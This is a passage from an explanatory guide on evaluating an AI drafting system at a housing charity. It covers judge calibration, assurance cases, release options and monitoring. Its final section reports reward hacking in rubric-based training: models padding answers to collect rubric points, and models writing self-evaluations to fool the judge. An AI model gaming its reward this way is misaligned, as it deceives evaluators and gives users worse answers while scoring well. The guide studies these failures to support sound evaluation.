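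| Judge | J on Gemma's biology answers | J on Qwen's biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

When Fiedler used one calibration for both models in the harder subject, one comparison showed a clearly negative difference although the true difference was positive. The confidence interval did not reflect this mistake because it accounts for sampling error, not the error from using one system's calibration on another.

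These judges were poor at biology, and a J near 0.1 is already a warning sign. But in Fiedler's simulations, borrowed calibration also made 95% intervals miss the true difference too often for fairly good judges, even when the two systems' values of J differed by just 0.05. He recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting both values, their difference, and the confidence interval for that difference. Sharing the calibration is indefensible if the interval excludes zero, and may still be wrong if it includes zero, because a small calibration set can easily miss a real difference.

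This check removes much of the saving, because the charity needs human grades for the new version to find out whether it could have done without them. So whenever the charity changes the system, caseworkers grade a fresh random sample of drafts, and the charity uses PPI++ to get a slightly more precise estimate from those grades.

### When the human grades are in doubt

All these methods treat the caseworkers' grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that either people agree or a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. If the human grades are wrong, the correction reproduces the error.

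Suppose that 180 of 200 drafts are really usable, and that the judge is perfect. The caseworkers share a dislike of blunt letters and wrongly fail 9 good ones. They therefore put 29 drafts in the unusable group. The judge fails only the 20 that deserve it, so its measured specificity is 20 ÷ 29, or 0.69, much like that of the charity's real judge. Its measured sensitivity is 1. It passes 90% of new drafts, which is exactly right, and the correction turns this into

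(0.90 + 0.69 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.69 − 1) ≈ 85.5%

which is the rate the caseworkers would have given. Nothing in the calibration data reveals whether the judge or the caseworkers made the mistake. The charity can find out only by going back to the drafts on which they differ and checking them against the guidance.

Some of those drafts will have no single right mark. In the trial batch, the pass rate ranged from 78% to 94% depending only on the voting rule. Each rule would sort the calibration drafts differently and give the judge a different sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected rate would only estimate the pass rate under the rule the charity had chosen. The same applies to drafts that a single caseworker could reasonably have marked either way. A larger calibration set would make the corrected rate more precise under any of these rules, but it couldn't show which rule the charity ought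 to use.

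## Making the decision and keeping it valid

On human grades, the share of usable drafts clears the charity's 85% requirement. But caseworkers found one serious error in 400 drafts, which isn't enough to show that the system meets the other requirement, a serious error rate of at most 1%. Somebody has to decide what to do with the system, and may later have to explain that decision to the charity's trustees or to a tenant who received a bad letter.

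### An argument that others can inspect

Engineers have long had to answer such questions about aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Many write an assurance case, which sets out a claim about a system and the argument and evidence for it. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case to be certified.

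*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. The writer states the main claim and the system, users and conditions it covers, then breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or an openly stated assumption. Together, the smaller claims must guarantee the larger one, which usually requires a side-claim, such as that the list of dangers is complete. Any doubt that could undermine a claim or a step in the argument is called a defeater. The writer must refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the risk is small.

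Assurance 2.0 also separates a measurement from what it means. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The planes that came back had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. But these planes had survived, so Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The charity measured that most caseworkers accepted 360 of 400 drafts. The argument has to connect that result to the useful claim, which is about drafts the system hasn't written yet.

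### How much confidence the argument gives

Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case in four ways. They check its logic, estimate probabilities, look for defeaters and consider the residual risks. They also weigh each piece of evidence, because some evidence would look much the same if the claim were false:

weight = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

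(They use the logarithm of this ratio.) To calculate the ratio, the charity has to pick two particular rates to compare. A system with a 90% rate of usable drafts is about 78 times as likely to produce exactly 360 usable drafts in 400 as one with an 85% rate. A system that makes serious errors in 0.25% of its drafts is only about five times as likely to produce exactly one such draft in 400 as one with a 1% rate. The same 400 drafts therefore give much weaker evidence about serious errors than about usability.

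Some people go on to calculate a single probability for the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), a level rarely justified for judgements about how people will behave.

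Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that multiplying in this way gives a thinner case a higher score. If the writer deletes one of the seven components, the total rises to 95.9%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend the method for general use. Their new method considers why a claim has several supports, and raises confidence when two different kinds of evidence address the same worry. They still calculate probabilities only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters.

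### Arguing for what you already want to release

A team that writes an assurance case has usually spent months on the system and wants to release it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases partly because they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

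The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, as finding that the plane's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially paperwork. He also blamed such safety cases for a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

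In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept that the bias is a natural concern and respond by making the opposing argument part of the work. The people writing the case record every defeater and what they did about it, and a different team can write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. That team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. Competent outside reviewers are also a good defence, but they usually arrive late. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws.

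This is a sensible reply, though largely untested. Habli and colleagues consider the worry about confirmation bias credible and say the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost is poor. A team could also fill its list of defeaters with objections it knows it can answer. The charity therefore asks a caseworker who has doubted the system from the start to write the countercase, and gives her the drafts as well as the results.

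### The charity's argument

The charity's main claim is that its caseworkers can use the system's drafts for all tenants' questions, because at least 85% are usable and at most 1% contain a serious error. The context is the current version of the system, the messages in the charity's inbox, and a caseworker who spends about three minutes on each draft and looks up any deadline in it. Six claims support the main one.

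| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bar reflects what caseworkers and tenants need | Timings of replies, and caseworkers' own rate of serious errors | Caseworkers may miss more errors in fluent drafts than in colleagues' replies |
| 2. The test messages resemble future ones | A random draw from the inbox, with one message per tenant | The mix of questions may change with the season |
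| 3. The grades are right | A frozen rubric, majority votes, and checks of disputed facts against the guidance | The graders may share a mistake, or the guidance may be wrong |
| 4. At least 85% of drafts are usable | 360 of 400, with a lower bound of 87.2% | The sample may be unusually lucky |
| 5. At most 1% contain a serious error | One in 400, compatible with a rate of nearly 1.2% | The evidence is too weak to support the claim |
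| 6. The system in use is the one the charity tested | Records of the versions of the model, instructions and guidance | The supplier may change the model without notice |

The side-claim is that these six cover everything that matters. The sceptical caseworker objects that a draft could reveal one tenant's details to another, which no criterion covers. The charity can refute this defeater because the system receives only one tenant's message at a time. It can't refute her next point, that nobody has observed whether busy caseworkers look up every deadline.

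All six claims have to hold, so the problem with the fifth is enough to leave the main claim without support. Bloomfield and Rushby would call it unsupported rather than false. The best estimate of the serious-error rate is still 0.25%, well within the limit.

### Release, hold back or something in between

The charity compares four options. The times assume that 90% of drafts are usable, whatever the question.

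| Option | Average minutes per reply | Evidence the charity would need |
|---|---|---|
| Release for all questions | 4.2 | A fresh test showing that at most 1% of drafts contain a serious error |
| Hold back | 12 | Reason to think that the errors would do more harm than the delay |
| Release only for questions without legal deadlines | 5.8 | A fresh test on those questions, and a reliable way to sort messages |
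| Add a second check | 5.2 | The share of serious errors that the check catches |

For a full release, the charity could check 1,049 new drafts and allow at most five serious errors, or slightly fewer because this is its second attempt. It could also raise the limit to 1.2%, but then it would be choosing the limit to fit the result.

A decision to hold the system back needs evidence too. For every 1,000 replies, caseworkers would spend 130 hours that the system could have saved, and tenants would wait longer. Caseworkers' own replies also contain serious errors. To measure the harm from waiting, the charity could count how many tenants missed a deadline while their messages were in the queue.

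If the charity chose the third option, it would need at least 299 fresh drafts without a serious error, because it chose the restriction after seeing where the error fell. If a fifth of the messages involve a legal deadline, and the one serious error was an invented deadline, the other 320 drafts contain no serious error. That is compatible with a rate of at most 0.93%, so the restricted system seems to pass. But a restriction chosen afterwards can exclude the failures in any sample.

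The charity would have to sort messages by what the answer needs to contain, which is harder than it sounds. The tenant who asked about her rent increase didn't mention a deadline, but the most important line in her letter was about one. To show with 95% confidence that the sorting misses at most 5% of deadline questions, the charity would have to test it on 59 of them and miss none.

For the second check, a colleague would take a minute to compare each draft with the guidance before it goes to the caseworker. The fifth claim would then be about drafts that reach caseworkers. The charity can support it by hiding known errors among ordinary drafts and counting how many the checkers catch. The original test gives 97.5% confidence that at most about 1.4% of drafts contain a serious error, so the check has to remove at least 28% of those errors to bring the rate down to 1%. If checkers catch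 14 of 30 hidden errors, the charity can be 97.5% confident that they catch at least 28% of such errors. Each of these two estimates has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, and the combined claim has the required 95% confidence. This works only if the hidden errors are as hard to spot as real ones and checkers are no more careful than usual during the trial.

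The charity chooses the second check because it can gather this evidence quickly and still keep most of the time savings. Suppose the checkers catch 24 of the 30. Then at most about 0.5% of the drafts that reach caseworkers contain a serious error. The charity releases the system with the check in place, even though this misses its five-minute target by 12 seconds.

The charity could drop the check later, once it has a longer record. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach to aircraft, in which regulators need enough confidence for the first few months and planes, and the operating record then supports wider use. But aircraft engineers have good reasons from the design to expect few or no critical faults. Without such reasons, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again. Nobody understands a language model as well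 as engineers understand a flight control system, so the charity has to rely much more on its record.

### What ends the argument's validity

The argument covers one system in one setting. If the developers change the model or its instructions, the 400 grades come from the old system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who used the previous version of a system to validate a tool that judges test results. If the requirements have changed even a little since then, Bloomfield and Rushby consider that evidence worthless unless the engineers know more about what changed. A new model can alter every draft, so the charity repeats the test. After correcting a telephone number in the guidance, it can reasonably check just a few drafts that use the number.

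New users can also invalidate the result, even if the system doesn't change. In the earlier example of sampling by group, 60% of drafts about eviction deadlines and 90% of the others were usable. If those rates stayed the same but eviction questions rose from 5% of the inbox to 25%, the overall share of usable drafts would fall from 88.5% to 82.5%.

Facts change too. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same EverydayBench outputs against changed web pages, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. When they ran three agents on two dates 30 days apart, they found no systematic decline. The old answers were out of date, but the agents could still find current information. The charity's system can also handle a change in the law if somebody updates its guidance, but a caseworker who saved a good draft in March shouldn't send it again in May. The charity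 also has to recheck old graded drafts before using them to test a judge model.

The last threat is that caseworkers may become less attentive. After a hundred good drafts, a caseworker may stop looking up deadlines. If caseworkers caught 90% of the serious errors that reached them at first and 60% a year later, four times as many would get through to tenants. Grading the drafts wouldn't reveal this decline, so the charity keeps hiding a few known errors in the drafts each month and, before the letters go out, removes any that the caseworkers miss.

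### Monitoring after release

Gerlach recommends continuing to grade a sample of real outputs after release. He suggests that if the new scores drift from the earlier ones, the test set may no longer represent real use. The graders or the model may also have changed, so a drop in the score is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause.

Each month, the charity draws 200 drafts at random and has caseworkers grade them before anyone edits them. The caseworkers use the same rubric and voting rules as in the original test. This takes time, but it gives the only unbiased estimate of the share of drafts that are usable.

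Edits are easier to collect, because the software can record what caseworkers change. But some caseworkers rewrite good sentences to suit their own style. Few edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that caseworkers have stopped reading them carefully. The charity can tell which is true by checking the random sample and the hidden errors.

Complaints can reveal faults that no grader thought of, but a tenant who trusts a wrong deadline has no reason to complain until it has passed. People who write little English may never complain at all. Praise is even less reliable, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew for being too flattering. Gerlach advises looking for clusters and treating individual complaints as noise. That makes sense for complaints about tone, but somebody should check the guidance the same day if there is even one credible report of a wrong eviction deadline.

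Gerlach also warns against running evaluations and then ignoring the results. The charity is more likely to act on a bad month if it has already agreed what counts as one. It decides to stop using the drafts if fewer than 170 of the 200 are usable. If the system's true share of usable drafts stays at 90%, it has about a 1% chance of falling below this threshold in a given month, or about 11% over a year. If the true share falls to 80%, the charity has a better than 95% chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

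A monthly sample is too small to monitor serious errors. Even if 1% of drafts contained one, 13% of monthly samples would include none of them. The charity therefore also counts the errors found in the second check, which covers every draft. It sets a rule that if two serious errors with the same cause turn up within a month, caseworkers write all replies on that subject themselves until somebody has corrected the fault and tested the correction. The charity also names the person who can stop the system without calling a meeting first.

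### Training against the rubric

A pass also means less if developers used the same rubric or judge model to build the system. In rubric-based training, a model writes several answers to a request, a judge model scores them against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answer that scored well. The model learns to produce what the judge rewards, which may differ from what users need.

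*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on training Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer medical questions. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of the training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the single sentence "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

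The reward was a sum of points, so easy points could more than make up for a missing decision. When researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of reward hacking, one of which is a judge that gives undeserved credit. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, did the grading, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later on. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

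The other cause is the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not using it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite early signs of trouble from 2025, when another team found that models in training wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. That team proposed adding criteria against this.

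These results come mostly from small models, and other AI models supplied the independent scores. The harm also depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both preferred the trained one in writing and dialogue.

One remedy, tested in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Without this, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%, while the training judge's score kept rising. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the later average to 57.4%, but stopping the ordinary training when the stronger judge's score peaked would have given a better model. To find that peak, developers need a measure that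 the training doesn't use. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest one that takes little compute. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the measure tracks the probability the model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups related criteria and gives points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference. The charity's pass rule resembles this grouping.

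Other remedies change how the rubric covers quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. They compared answers separately on each aspect and used overall preferences to find aspects the rubric had missed. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric's faults before training.

The charity doesn't train models, but its developers rewrite the system's instructions, and keeping whichever version scores best on the rubric would create a milder form of the same pressure. The charity also asks its supplier whether the model has trained on similar rubrics or with the judge model the charity uses. In each new test, caseworkers record whether they would send a draft after light editing before they apply the rubric to it. If a new version's drafts pass the rubric more often but caseworkers wouldn't send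 more of them, the charity revises the rubric before trusting the higher score.
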